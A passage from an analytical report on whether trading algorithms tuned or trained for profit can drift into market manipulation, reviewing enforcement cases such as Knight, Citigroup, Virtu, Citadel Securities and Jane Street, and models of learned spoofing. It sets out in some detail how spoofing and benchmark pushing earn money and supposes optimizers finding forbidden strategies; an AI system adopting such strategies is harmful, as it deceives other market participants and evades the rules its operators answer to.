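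An execution algorithm limited the damage by dividing the remaining orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10, when the trader noticed a strange risk figure and cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The desk responsible for monitoring that morning had 284 alerts about the oversized orders on its system while its staff were phoning other desks and checking newswires to find out why the market had dropped.

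The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case.

### Why neither failure was optimization

The FCA said the algorithm that sold shares for CGML, Citigroup's London company, "performed as CGML expected". It correctly carried out its task on a basket thousands of times too large. Knight's router did something nobody intended, because it lacked a counter. Neither program searched for a higher score.

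The losses alone do not establish this, since a faulty program can also make money by luck. But Power Peg would have sent the same orders whether or not they made money, while an optimizer drops a behaviour that stops being profitable. Better engineering should also make failures like Knight's rarer, whereas a better optimizer may find more ways to profit from breaking a rule. The two cases are good evidence that automated systems can do a lot of damage quickly, but they are not evidence about whether an optimizer will find a forbidden way to reach its goal.

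Knight and Citigroup may themselves have been optimizers, as Athena arguably was, if they skimped on checks to save money. Neither regulator describes anyone weighing the cost of a check against the risk, but both firms had been warned. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly generated live quotes from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering more broadly whether others could send erroneous orders. The PRA and Citigroup's own auditors had criticized the bank's trading controls repeatedly since 2018.

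A large loss also gives a firm a strong reason to fix the fault. Citigroup cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million within three days of the error, and added a hard limit of $4 billion on whole baskets within eleven days. Firms have been much slower to stop their own programs from trading with each other.

### When a firm's programs trade with each other

Suppose a firm runs two programs that trade the same share. One buys after sharp falls to profit from a rebound. After one such fall, it has a bid in the order book for 300 shares at $20.00. The other program follows trends, so after the same fall it sells 300 shares at the best available price, which happens to be the first program's bid. Apart from any exchange fees, the firm's holdings are unchanged, but the public data include a trade of 300 shares. An engineer who tested the programs separately would find nothing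 wrong with either.

A few self-trades do little harm. But FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that they sometimes made up more than 5% of a security's volume on a given day, which can make a quiet market look busy. It also expected firms to keep tolerating self-trading "rather than incur the costs necessary to prevent it", according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2014).

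FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) explains the rule that followed. The rule defines self-trades as unintentional, so regulators do not need to prove intent to deceive. Firms must have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or from related ones. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they fall within the same smallest unit of a firm's internal controls. A firm can rebut this by showing, for example, that different people supervise them. Self-trades between unrelated algorithms generally count as genuine trades, although the SEC warned in its order that frequent ones may raise a presumption of intent.

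CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and other futures exchanges, uses the term wash trade more broadly. Its rule covers firms that reasonably should have known that their orders would trade with each other, so a wash-trade finding there does not show that anyone meant to fake trading activity. According to CME Group's *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020), trades between otherwise independent algorithms may break the rule if the same team runs the algorithms and the trades are more than incidental.

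Tanius Technology paid a $95,000 fine under this rule in 2025 because its automated orders in US Treasury futures had repeatedly traded with each other between March and October 2023. FX News Group's *CME Group fines Tanius Technology for alleged violations of CBOT rules* reports that Tanius had built a function to prevent this but had not applied it consistently across its strategies.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase provides a clearer example of two programs trading with each other. Between 2015 and 2018, it ran Hedger and Replicator on its own exchange, GDAX. The Block's *Coinbase settles with CFTC for $6.5 million over data reporting* reports that both programs helped connect GDAX with the company's platform for retail customers. Their orders sometimes matched, and the resulting trades went into the data that Coinbase sent to price and index providers. The CFTC's charge concerned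 what Coinbase told the public about these trades, alleging that it recklessly reported false, misleading or inaccurate information. Coinbase paid $6.5 million in 2021 to settle this charge and another about an employee's wash trades, and Payments Dive notes that it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Self-trades can also be planned or result from a simple fault. Traders at DV Trading deliberately traded with themselves and each other in 2014 and 2015, which earned the firm fee credits that depended on its trading volume, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017). At Aardvark Trading, a configuration error caused the self-trades. The program shut itself down after too many trades, and the firm restarted it without finding the error, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2016).

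### Closer to an emergent violation, but not one

Self-trades between strategies resemble emergent violations more than Knight's failure does. Nobody intends them, and each program works as its designers wanted. Each program's objective covers its own trades but not who is on the other side, so the ban on self-trading is an unstated rule, which the programs break by pursuing their objectives competently.

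The main difference between an accidental violation and an emergent one is that the accidental breach earns nothing. The trend-following program would have made just as much profit by selling to an unrelated buyer, so training it for higher profit would not teach it to seek out the firm's own bids.

Allston Trading's self-trades were a little closer to that. When one of its programs switched between buying and selling, it sent a request to cancel its old order and sometimes sent the new one before the exchange had confirmed the cancellation, so the two orders could trade with each other. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015) found that Allston had not designed its systems to do this but should have known that it could happen. Waiting for each confirmation would have slowed the programs, and speed is often profitable in these markets. A search for the most profitable settings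 might therefore have favoured not waiting, with self-trades as a side effect, although the notice does not suggest that Allston ran such a search.

Firms also have little reason to look for self-trades. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024) reports that Budo Trading, which traded cryptocurrency futures by hand and by program, received several notices about its self-trades but did not investigate sufficiently. It wrongly believed that its clearing firm had switched on a function to block them. The fine was $50,000. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* reports a median fine of $40,000 for all offences between 2018 and 2024. Of the 846 notices in that period, 144 cited wash trading, whether deliberate or not.

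Different incentives could turn these accidents into emergent violations. If an exchange pays for volume, as it did in DV Trading's case, self-trades raise the firm's income. An automatic search that counted those payments as profit would favour settings that made the firm's programs trade with each other more often, even if nobody had thought of self-trading. The same could happen if a firm trained each program only on its own profit. One program could raise its score by learning to trade against a weaker one, but the firm would gain nothing from these trades and would pay fees on them.

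## Has any enforcement case been traced to optimization rather than intent?

Regulators in France, South Korea and India have each pursued a large automated trading firm over a trading pattern that could have come from a lawful strategy. None traced the pattern to machine learning or to a search over settings. The public evidence of purpose is also weaker than it was against Coscia, Athena or Sarao, so other explanations are harder to rule out. This section covers only prominent cases, and an energy regulator or an exchange's disciplinary committee may have traced a violation to optimization in a case not included here.

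### Virtu's short-lived orders in Paris

In December 2015 the French markets regulator, the AMF, fined Virtu Financial Europe €5 million for market manipulation and for breaking Euronext's rules. The conduct dated from 2009, when the company was called Madison Tyler Europe. It traded with its own money on Euronext and four alternative platforms. Its program identified the best bid or offer for a share on one platform, usually Euronext, then placed four limit orders at a slightly different price.

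A program of this general kind can make money honestly. Suppose the best bid for a share on the main exchange is €50.00, and the program bids €49.99 on four smaller platforms. When someone sells to it on one of those platforms, it sells the same number of shares on the main exchange and earns a cent per share. If the main bid drops to €49.98 before that happens, buying at €49.99 would lose a cent per share, so the program cancels its four bids and places four lower ones, sending eight messages without making a trade.

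The AMF found that, across 27 shares in the CAC 40, the main Paris share index, the firm accounted for 62.7% of messages on Euronext Paris but only 2% of trades, according to The TRADE. Two-thirds of its orders lasted less than a second, and a quarter lasted less than ten milliseconds.

Coscia's large orders were about as brief, but each helped a small order on the opposite side to trade. The AMF describes no such pairing in Virtu's strategy. It objected that the orders distorted the picture of supply and demand that others saw in the order book. AMF's *La Commission des sanctions de l'Autorité des marchés financiers sanctionne Virtu Financial* explains that other exchange members could not tell that a single participant was behind the intense activity. A trader who saw the bids appear and disappear might have thought they came from many buyers.

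That reasoning holds whether or not anyone at the firm wanted to mislead, and whether or not the firm gained from the false impression. In the example above, quick cancellation raises profit because it avoids bad trades, and would do so even if every other trader ignored the orders. A search for the best settings would therefore favour fast cancellation and produce the false impression as a side effect, without rewarding deception.

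The AMF also fined Euronext Paris €5 million for failing to operate the market neutrally and impartially. Euronext (2015) denied favouring one member over others, called the fine disproportionate and anachronistic, and announced an appeal. It described its conduct in 2009 as pilot programmes linked to high-frequency practices that were then new to Europe. If the exchange was accommodating heavy order traffic at the time, the trading firm's staff had less reason to think it forbidden. That would weaken the case for a deliberate plan, though the orders would be no less confusing to other traders.

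### Citadel Securities' buying in South Korea

In January 2023 South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) announced a penalty of 11.88 billion won, then about $9.7 million, for disturbing the stock market with high-frequency trading. It was the country's first penalty of this kind. The FSC's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023) calls the firm only "securities firm A", but Reuters' *S.Korea fines Citadel Securities for stock algorithm trading breaches* (2023) identifies it as Citadel Securities, an American trading firm.

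The FSC objected to a combination of two kinds of buy order. Suppose the best bid for a share is 10,000 won, and other traders offer 200 shares at 10,050 and more at 10,100. The program first buys all 200 with an immediate-or-cancel order, which trades at once with whatever is available and cancels any unfilled part of the order. The best offer is now 10,100. The program then bids 10,050, where nobody else is bidding, and cancels that bid soon after. While the bid stands, the mid-price is 50 won higher than before the two orders.

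In the FSC's example, from May 2018, the firm sent 34 buy orders for one stock. Nineteen used up the shares on offer at the best price, and fifteen filled gaps between the best bid and the best offer. The price rose by about 3.5% in roughly a minute.

The FSC counted 6,796 such periods in 264 stocks between October 2017 and May 2018. That is about 45 a day, while the firm traded an average of 1,422 stocks daily for a total of more than 500 billion won. If the program had a routine for pushing prices up, it used it sparingly. A general buying program could also have produced the pattern occasionally, for instance when few shares were on offer. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right, partly because the FSC may have included only the clearest episodes.

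A feedback loop could produce the pattern without any such routine. If a program treats a rising price as a reason to buy, its first purchase could raise the price and trigger a second, and so on for a minute. This would be a malfunction if the firm ended up with overpriced shares. But if other traders usually followed and the firm sold to them at a profit, a search over settings would keep the loop, and the breach would be emergent. To tell which happened, we would need to know what the firm did with the shares afterwards, and the FSC's announcement covers only the buying.

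The FSC did not need to settle this, because none of its findings concerned what anyone at the firm wanted. It applied a rule against "market disturbance", in force since July 2015, which covers conduct less serious than traditional manipulation. It found that the orders were likely to change prices and volumes artificially and could make a stock seem more actively traded than it was, and that the method was not generally accepted. It added that the firm had not sufficiently explained how it had allowed for the particular features of Korean markets, and had not provided the source code.

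Citadel Securities challenged the fine and won in the lower court. According to *Financial regulator's sanctions tested by mounting wave of courtroom battles* (Park, 2026), the judgment exposed weaknesses in the regulator's legal rationale, and the regulator has appealed. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor quoted in the article, said that regulators have to establish intent, responsibility and causality with great precision in complex areas such as unfair trading. The victory may not last, since two other firms had Korean fines for illegal short selling overturned in the lower courts and both then lost on appeal.

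### Jane Street and India's bank index

The Indian case involves far more money. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, or about $503 million at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It issued the interim order without first hearing the firm. The order barred Jane Street from the market and gave it at most three months to close its open derivatives positions (Fortune, 2025).

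SEBI alleges a two-part strategy on expiry days, when options on the index make their final payout. In an example with invented numbers, a firm buys enough bank shares to push the index from 50,000 to 50,300. While the index is high, the firm builds an options position that gains 500,000 rupees for every point the index falls. It then sells the shares, and the index drops back to 50,000. The firm loses 20 million rupees by buying the shares high and selling them low, but it makes 150 million on the options.

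Jane Street denies manipulation and calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, which profits when the index is cheaper in one market than in another. If the shares in the index cost the equivalent of 50,000 points while the options imply a price of 50,100, an arbitrageur can buy the shares, take the opposite position in options, and earn the 100 points when the prices converge, whichever way the index moves.

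The two explanations imply different position sizes. In an arbitrage, the shares and the options should roughly balance, since each protects the firm against losses on the other. If the options position is much larger, most of it is a bet on the index, and the firm benefits if its share trades move the index in the direction it bet on. But the firm may honestly expect the index to move that way, so a mismatch is evidence of a motive but doesn't prove one.

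In October 2026 Jane Street's lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the index stocks had risen when the firm was selling. The firm could still have lowered the index by making the stocks rise less than they otherwise would have. For example, if good news would have lifted the shares by 0.5% and heavy selling held the rise to 0.3%, the selling lowered the index even though the shares rose. A fall during its sales wouldn't prove that the firm caused it either. Both sides need an estimate of how the price would have moved without the firm.

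Jane Street has also argued that earlier inquiries by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If the firm is right about those inquiries, trained investigators reached different conclusions about its trading.

The dispute in the tribunal has so far been mostly about documents. Jane Street wants a report by SEBI's surveillance department, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and order logs that identify its counterparties. SEBI's counsel replied that the regulator had already supplied more than 10 gigabytes of data and that the firm should explain its trades. Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) quotes counsel as saying the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm did so satisfactorily. SEBI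 considers the counterparties irrelevant because it does not allege collusion with them. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, and SEBI said its investigation was still under way, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI lifted the trading bar in July 2025, after Jane Street deposited the disputed sum in escrow, but as of early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

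In April 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium for poaching traders who ran a secret and highly profitable Indian options strategy. The lawsuit drew SEBI's attention, according to *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades*. If the firm feared that departing traders could take the strategy with them, they presumably understood how it worked, so a learning algorithm is unlikely to have found it without their knowledge. Their understanding doesn't establish whether the strategy was manipulative. SEBI also accuses the firm of disregarding warnings in February 2025. After those warnings, the firm would have found it harder to plead ignorance, even if a harmful pattern had begun as a by-product.

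### How repeated tuning could lead to spoofing

Gregg Berman worked at the SEC for more than five years before joining the professional services firm EY. DeFrancesco's *Spoofing* reports that Berman, speaking at a New York conference around the time of Coscia's conviction, thought it entirely conceivable that people could keep tweaking an algorithm until it began to spoof, even though neither the developers nor the traders intended this.

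His argument doesn't depend on machine learning. Take a market-making program that keeps a second bid a few price steps below its main one. The deeper bid has an honest use, since it will be near the front of the queue if the price falls that far. The program sets the size of this bid by a simple formula:

$$q = q_0 + bI$$

Here $q_0$ is a basic size, $I$ is the number of shares the program holds, and $b$ is a setting engineers can adjust. A cautious market maker wants $b$ to be negative, because a program that already holds shares should try to buy fewer. If $q_0$ is 500 and the program holds 100 shares, $b=-1$ gives a bid for 400. With $b=5$, the program bids for 1,000 shares even though it already has shares to sell.

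A second setting, $d$, makes the program cancel the deeper bid once the market price comes within $d$ steps of it. Engineers raise $d$ because the program has been losing money by buying in falling markets, and profits improve. Later they test values of $b$ from −5 to 5, a range that looks neutral, and 5 earns the most. The large bid now almost never trades, so its size costs nothing. Other traders see demand for 1,000 shares and raise their prices, so the program sells its 100 shares for more.

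Each change on its own might pass a review. A high $d$ with a negative $b$ describes a careful market maker. A high $b$ with a low $d$ is a poor strategy, since the program would often buy shares it doesn't need. Only a high $d$ and a high $b$ together amount to spoofing, and the firm's test results would show them only as the most profitable pair.

Tuning could lead the program to spoof only if the firm tests settings in the live market, in a simulation where other traders respond, or on records of its own earlier experiments. Many firms instead tune programs by replaying recorded market data. The traders in a recording cannot react to a bid that was not there at the time, so the large bid would not raise the price. It would only add unwanted shares on the rare occasions when it traded, and the search would reject it.

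Live tests can pick up effects too small for a person to notice. Suppose the profit on each round trip varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of €10, and the new setting adds an average of $\delta$ = 10 cents. The difference between two averages, each taken over $n$ round trips, has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the gain to be twice the standard error, the firm needs

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 80{,}000$$

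round trips on each setting. A program that completes 20,000 a day on each would get there in four days. Coscia understood the effect before he commissioned any software, but a firm that compares settings this way could adopt the same manipulation without anybody having had the idea.

Still, the argument shows only that drift is possible. If a program had two settings, an engineer who looked at the result would probably wonder why the program bids for more shares when it already has too many. Drift is more plausible when a firm tunes dozens of settings together and reviews only profit.

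Others in DeFrancesco's article explain why a simple definition of spoofing would not solve the problem. John Zecca of the Nasdaq exchange said that neither a lack of intent to trade nor a lack of connection with the market is enough by itself to identify spoofing. Greg Wood, who handled algorithmic execution at Deutsche Bank, worried about ordinary programs that display 100 shares of a 1,000-share order to avoid moving the price. These programs also give others a wrong idea of demand, but they understate it, whereas spoofers overstate it.

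Berman advised looking at the trader's whole strategy and asking for the economic reason behind the cancellations. For a tuned program, the staff's only honest answer may be that the setting scored best, and an investigator would then have to find out why.

### What evidence would separate tuning from intent

The source code that Citadel Securities withheld might not have shown whether the conduct came from optimization or intent. Coscia's code revealed his intent, but the tuned market maker's formula is legitimate for some values of $b$ and deceptive for others, and the code holds only the final value. It would be more useful to see the firm's test records of which values it tried, whether it tested them live, how each scored, and who approved the final one.

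Staff messages would also help, as they did in the case against Athena. If the engineers in the example had compared profits in their messages but never mentioned the large bid's effect on other traders, that would point towards an emergent violation. The omission would be weak evidence, however, because people who know they are breaking the law may avoid writing about it.

An investigator could also rerun the program with $b$ set to −1 in a few live sessions. If the extra profit disappeared, and the records showed that it had come from prices rising after the large bid appeared, then the deception had been profitable.

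The French statistics on order lifetimes and the Korean count of disturbances contain none of this information. In India, the order logs that Jane Street has requested could help both sides estimate the firm's effect on prices, but the firm itself would hold the records of how it built and adjusted the strategy.

### The cases compared

The table gives the most likely origin of each violation described so far. "Accident" means a self-trade that nobody intended and that earned the firm nothing, even though the firm's programs may have worked as designed. Confidence refers to the judgment about origin, so it can be low even where the facts of the trading are clear.

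| Case | Conduct | Evidence of purpose | Likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Spoofing with two programs | Programmer's testimony and the cancellation rules | Designed | Very high |
| Sarao | Spoofing by program and by hand | Guilty plea and instructions to programmers | Designed | Very high |
| Edge Financial Technologies | Software that Sarao used for spoofing | Strong for Sarao, unproved for Thakkar | Designed by the customer | High |
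| Athena | Marking the close | Emails about price impact | Designed | High |
| DV Trading | Wash trades that earned fee credits | Exchange's finding that traders did it deliberately | Deliberate; no program needed | High |
| Urra | Spoofing in bond futures, which he denied | Trading pattern | Deliberate, if the FCA is right | Medium |
| Knight | Runaway orders and short-selling breaches | None; staff tried to stop the orders | Malfunction | Very high |
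| Citigroup | Sale of a hugely oversized basket | None; the trader cancelled it | Malfunction through a user's error | Very high |
| Aardvark | Self-trades | None; a configuration error | Malfunction | High |
| Tanius | Self-trades | None; it had built a function to prevent them | Accident | High |
| Budo | Self-trades by hand and by program | None; it believed a block was active | Accident | Medium |
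| Coinbase | Self-trades that entered published data | None for the two programs' trades | Accident | Medium |
| Allston | Self-trades when switching sides | None; the exchange found no such design | Accident, possibly favoured by the pursuit of speed | Medium |
| Virtu | Masses of very short-lived orders | None in the AMF's outline of the strategy | Side effect of a strategy with a lawful use | Low |
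| Citadel Securities | Bursts of buying that raised prices | Order pattern only | Unclear; designed, malfunction and emergent are all possible | Very low |
| Jane Street | Alleged manipulation of a share index | Alleged two-part strategy and disregarded warnings | Designed if SEBI is right; otherwise no violation | Low |

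## Why can maximizing profit lead to manipulation?

The public records on Virtu, Citadel Securities and Jane Street don't show how the firms arrived at their strategies. A simple enough theoretical model can still show when a search for profit would end in manipulation, because a short calculation gives the most profitable behaviour.

### A contract that pays the benchmark price

Suppose a trader holds $B$ units of a contract that pays out at a benchmark price, which comes from trading in some underlying asset. Buying $q$ units of the asset raises the benchmark by $\lambda q$, so the contract gains $B\lambda q$. The purchase itself loses money, since the trader pushes the price up while buying and sells after it has fallen back. If that loss is $\kappa q^2$, total profit is

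$$B\lambda q-\kappa q^2, \qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad q^*=\frac{B\lambda}{2\kappa}.$$

With $B$ = 1,000, $\lambda$ = 0.01 and $\kappa$ = 0.02, the trader buys 250 units, losing 1,250 on the purchase and gaining 2,500 on the contract. With $B$ = 0, the trader buys nothing.

The first unit bought adds about 10 to the contract's value and costs only 0.02, so a trader who holds any of the contract can profit by buying some. A trading fee would create a minimum holding below which moving the price is unprofitable. With a fee of 50 cents per unit bought, that minimum would be 50 units of the contract.

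A search can find the most profitable purchase without anyone knowing $\lambda$ or thinking about the benchmark. An algorithm that tried buying 200, 250 and 300 units would record average profits of 1,200, 1,250 and 1,200, so it would choose to buy 250.

Whether a program learns to manipulate depends more on what the firm counts as profit than on how powerful the program's search is. Suppose one desk holds the contract and another runs the buying program. If the firm scores the program only on its own desk's trades, it has in effect set $B$ to zero, and the program learns to stop manipulating. Scoring it on company-wide profit restores $B$. In Athena's case, $B$ corresponds to the order waiting in the closing auction, and in SEBI's account of Jane Street it corresponds to the options.

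Someone can add the law to the objective too. In a talk at Oxford, Cartea (2020) described a model of an investor who spoofs to sell at a better price but expects to pay a fine for it. As the expected fine rises, the investor spoofs less, and a large enough fine ends the spoofing. In the benchmark example, an expected fine of 4 per unit bought would cut the purchase from 250 units to 150, and a fine of 10 would stop it.

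### Buying and reselling at a profit

A trader with no such contract could still try to profit from moving the price, by buying an asset and then selling it. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define price manipulation as a round trip (a series of trades that leaves the trader's holdings unchanged) with a positive expected profit. Their definition doesn't require deception and isn't based on any statute. The trader has no view on where the price is going and knows only how it responds to trades.

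Suppose each unit bought raises the price by 0.02 and each unit sold lowers it by 0.01. A trader who buys 100 units, one after another, pays an average of about 1.00 above the starting price and pushes the price up by 2.00. Selling them lowers the price by only 1.00, so the average sale is about 1.50 above the starting price, and the trader gains about 50. The profit grows with the square of the quantity, so 1,000 units would earn about 5,000.

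If purchases and sales moved the price equally and in proportion to their size, the average buying and selling prices would be the same, and the trader would lose the trading costs. But if one large trade moves the price less than many small ones, the trader can profit even when purchases and sales have equal effects. Suppose a trade of one unit moves the price by 0.01 in either direction, while a trade of 100 units moves it by only 0.10. Buying 100 units one at a time raises the price by 1.00, at an average of about 0.50 above the starting price. Selling all 100 in one trade then brings in 0.90 per unit above the starting price, for a profit of about 40 before trading costs.

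Huberman and Stanzl prove that if a trade's effect on the price is permanent and doesn't depend on when the trade is made, only an effect proportional to the size of the trade rules out unlimited profits of this kind. If trades also have a temporary effect that disappears before the next trade, only the permanent effect has to be proportional.

Manipulation can also be profitable when the effect of trades on the price changes over time. In one of their examples, the price starts at 10, and each unit bought in the first two periods, when the market is thin, raises it by 1. In the third period, the market is deep and trades have no effect on the price. A trader who buys 5 units at 15 and another 5 at 20 can then sell all ten at 20, for a profit of 25.

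Real price effects also fade gradually, and whether a round trip can then make money depends on details of the model. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, showed that if the effect of a trade fades exponentially, some round trip will make money on average unless the effect is proportional to trade size. Alfonsi and Schied (2010), in *Optimal trade execution and absence of price manipulations in limit order book models*, used a related model of the order book with exponential recovery and found no profitable round trip, even when effects were not proportional to trade size.

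### A flawed model or a real opportunity?

Most researchers in this field would treat a profitable round trip as a sign that the model is wrong. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) requires any viable model to rule out profitable round trips, and warns that a portfolio algorithm using a model that allows them would become unstable. Modelling shortcuts can create them. In *Optimal trade execution and price manipulation* (2011), manipulation can appear when the order book is modelled with no gap between the best bid and offer. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) includes trading frictions and proves that no round trip in its model makes a profit from execution alone.

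An optimizer trained to maximize profit can learn any profitable strategy, including one a person would have reservations about. If a firm trained a program in a simulator where purchases moved prices twice as much as sales, the program would learn to buy and resell endlessly. That strategy would probably lose money in the real market, and the firm would have a malfunctioning program. A program that found a real opportunity would make money in live trading too.

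The data do not always show whether an apparent profit opportunity is real or comes from a flawed model. Some of the studies that Huberman and Stanzl review found that large purchases move prices more than large sales, and others found the opposite. Taken literally, either finding would mean that traders could make unlimited profits. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that a better model would let the effect of trades vary over time. I find that more plausible, since nobody has made unlimited profits this way.

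Palmari, Lillo and Eisler (2024), in *Optimal execution in a time-varying environment*, estimated how strongly trades moved Microsoft's share price in June 2021 and found that this effect changed greatly within the day. They also prove that if the permanent effect of trades shrinks too quickly relative to the temporary one, the cheapest way to sell a holding may include buying more of it. Researchers call this transaction-triggered price manipulation.

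A small example in their framework shows how it works. A program has to sell 300 shares in two steps.

- In the first step, every share traded worsens the program's own price by 0.2 cents. It also moves the market price permanently by 0.2 cents.
- In the second step the market is deeper, and every share traded worsens the program's price by only 0.075 cents.

If the program may only sell, it should wait and sell all 300 shares in the second step. It then receives 22.5 cents a share less than the starting price, which costs it €67.50. If it first buys 100 shares, it pays 20 cents above the starting price for each and raises the market price by 20 cents. It can then sell 400 shares at only 10 cents below the starting price. The two trades together cost €60.

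Someone who only bought 100 shares and resold them in this market would lose €7.50. The purchase pays only because the program already has 300 shares to sell, which play the same role as the contract in the benchmark example. So a program with an objective as harmless as keeping its selling cost low could learn to push prices. A market can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still reward manipulation by anyone who holds a position. The benchmark example passes the test, since every purchase loses money when $B$ is zero.

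Their test also leaves out spoofing, because it covers only market orders, and a spoofer moves the price with limit orders.

### A market maker that may place large orders

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, ask when a learning market maker would spoof. For their main results they don't train an algorithm. They work out which strategy is best and assume that a good learning algorithm will find it, which leaves open what an agent learns from limited experience. (Simulations with trained agents address that.)

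Their model moves in time steps of, say, one second. The state at each step consists of the market maker's inventory $q$, which is negative if it owes shares, and the condition $\omega$ of the order book. The book is buy-heavy if the best bid has more than twice the volume of the best offer, sell-heavy if the reverse is true, and neutral otherwise.

The market maker chooses among seven actions:

- a limit order to buy or to sell one unit at the best price;
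- a large limit order to buy or to sell at the best price;
- a market order to buy or to sell one unit;
- nothing.

Any limit order that has not traded disappears before the next step. The objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\left(Y_t-\alpha q_{t+1}^2\right)\right],$$

where $Y_t$ is the change in wealth during step $t$ and $\delta$, a number below one, gives less weight to later steps. The penalty $\alpha$ measures how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. A limit order that trades earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. Like the earlier market-making objective, this one leaves out the law.

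The best action satisfies the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the value of the state that the action leads to:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\Big\{\bar u(s,a)+\delta\sum_{\omega'}p(\omega'\mid\omega,a)\sum_{q'}p(q'\mid q,a)\,V(\omega',q')\Big\}.$$

Here $\bar u(s,a)$ is the expected reward from action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(\omega',q')$ is the value of continuing from the next state with the best strategy. The first $p$ is the probability of each condition of the book at the next step, and the second is the probability of each inventory level.

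Cartea and colleagues assume that at most one unit of a large order can trade, so a large buy order and a one-unit buy order have the same $\bar u$ and the same effect on inventory. They differ only in $p(\omega'\mid\omega,a)$. In their model, a large buy order always makes the book buy-heavy at the next step. They explain that other traders react with a delay and add their own bids, so the book stays tilted after the large order has gone.

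In the paper, spoofing means placing a large buy order and then, at the next step, a sell order of either size, or placing a large sell order and then a buy order of either size.

### Why the sequence pays

Other traders' reactions to the order book make the sequence worthwhile. Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to estimate how often a one-unit order at the back of the queue would have traded. These are the chances for Apple within one second:

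| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Buy | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

A market maker holds several Apple shares and is planning its next two orders. In this example, the order book starts neutral and stays neutral unless a large order tilts it. Two small sell orders, each with a 12.9% chance of trading, produce 0.26 trades on average. A small buy followed by a small sell produces 0.28. A large buy followed by a small sell produces 0.34, because the large buy tilts the book and gives the sell order a 19.1% chance of trading. Each trade earns half the spread, so choosing the large buy over the small one raises average income across the two steps by 22%.

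But the large buy uses up a step when the market maker could have sold. Two small sells reduce its inventory by 0.26 shares on average, while the large buy and the sell reduce it by only 0.04. A market maker that gives high priority to reducing its inventory should therefore sell directly. In the full model, spoofing is never the best strategy for a market maker with any inventory once $\alpha$ exceeds a certain level.

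The highest $\alpha$ at which spoofing is profitable is proportional to the spread, because all rewards in the model are either half-spreads or inventory penalties. As the spread approaches zero, limit orders earn almost nothing and market orders cost almost nothing, so the market maker just trades its inventory away.

In this Apple example, the market maker does not mind if its large order trades, because that would also earn half a spread. Cartea and colleagues found the same in the full model. For Amazon, in the state they plotted, the sequence was best only when the market maker preferred the large order to trade. For Cisco, there was also a range of $\alpha$ in which it preferred the order not to trade. Their later slides, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), use "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker prefers the large order not to trade,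 and call cases where it prefers the order to trade manipulation for a round-trip trade.

The US definition of spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order. A market maker that would welcome having its order filled may therefore fall outside the definition, even though other traders get the same false impression of demand.

### How general is the result?

Cartea and colleagues reduce the question to conditions on the chances that orders trade. Write $p^a$ for the chance that a sell order trades and $p^b$ for a buy order, with BH and SH for buy-heavy and sell-heavy books. The main conditions are

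$$p^b_{BH}<p^a_{BH}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p^a_{SH}<p^b_{SH}.$$

So sell orders must be more likely to trade than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. For Apple at one second, the chance of trading in a buy-heavy book is 19.1% for sell orders and 11.8% for buy orders. In a sell-heavy book, it is 10.5% for sell orders and 22.0% for buy orders. A sell order's chance must also rise as the book goes from sell-heavy through neutral to buy-heavy, and a buy order's chance must fall. If all this holds, the best strategy includes spoofing for some range of $\alpha$.

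Cartea and colleagues tested six large technology stocks at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. The main conditions held every time. (The required ordering failed once, by a ten-thousandth, in Tesla's figures.)

The conditions are so mild that I expect most order books to meet them, so the theorem applies broadly. But it guarantees only that some range of $\alpha$ exists, and that range could be narrow or far from what real market makers choose.

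A more serious doubt is whether a buy-heavy order book itself makes sell orders trade faster. The books in the Nasdaq data were buy-heavy mostly because people wanted to buy, and real buyers make sell orders trade faster whether or not anyone looks at the book. A single false order adds no real buyers, so it might raise the chance of a sale by much less than the move from 12.9% to 19.1%. Cartea and colleagues do consider large orders that sometimes fail to tilt the book. For most of the stocks, their result holds up to a failure rate somewhere between 20% and 50%, but for Cisco and Intel the limit is between 4% and 20%. However, they still assume that an order that does tilt the book brings the full benefit.

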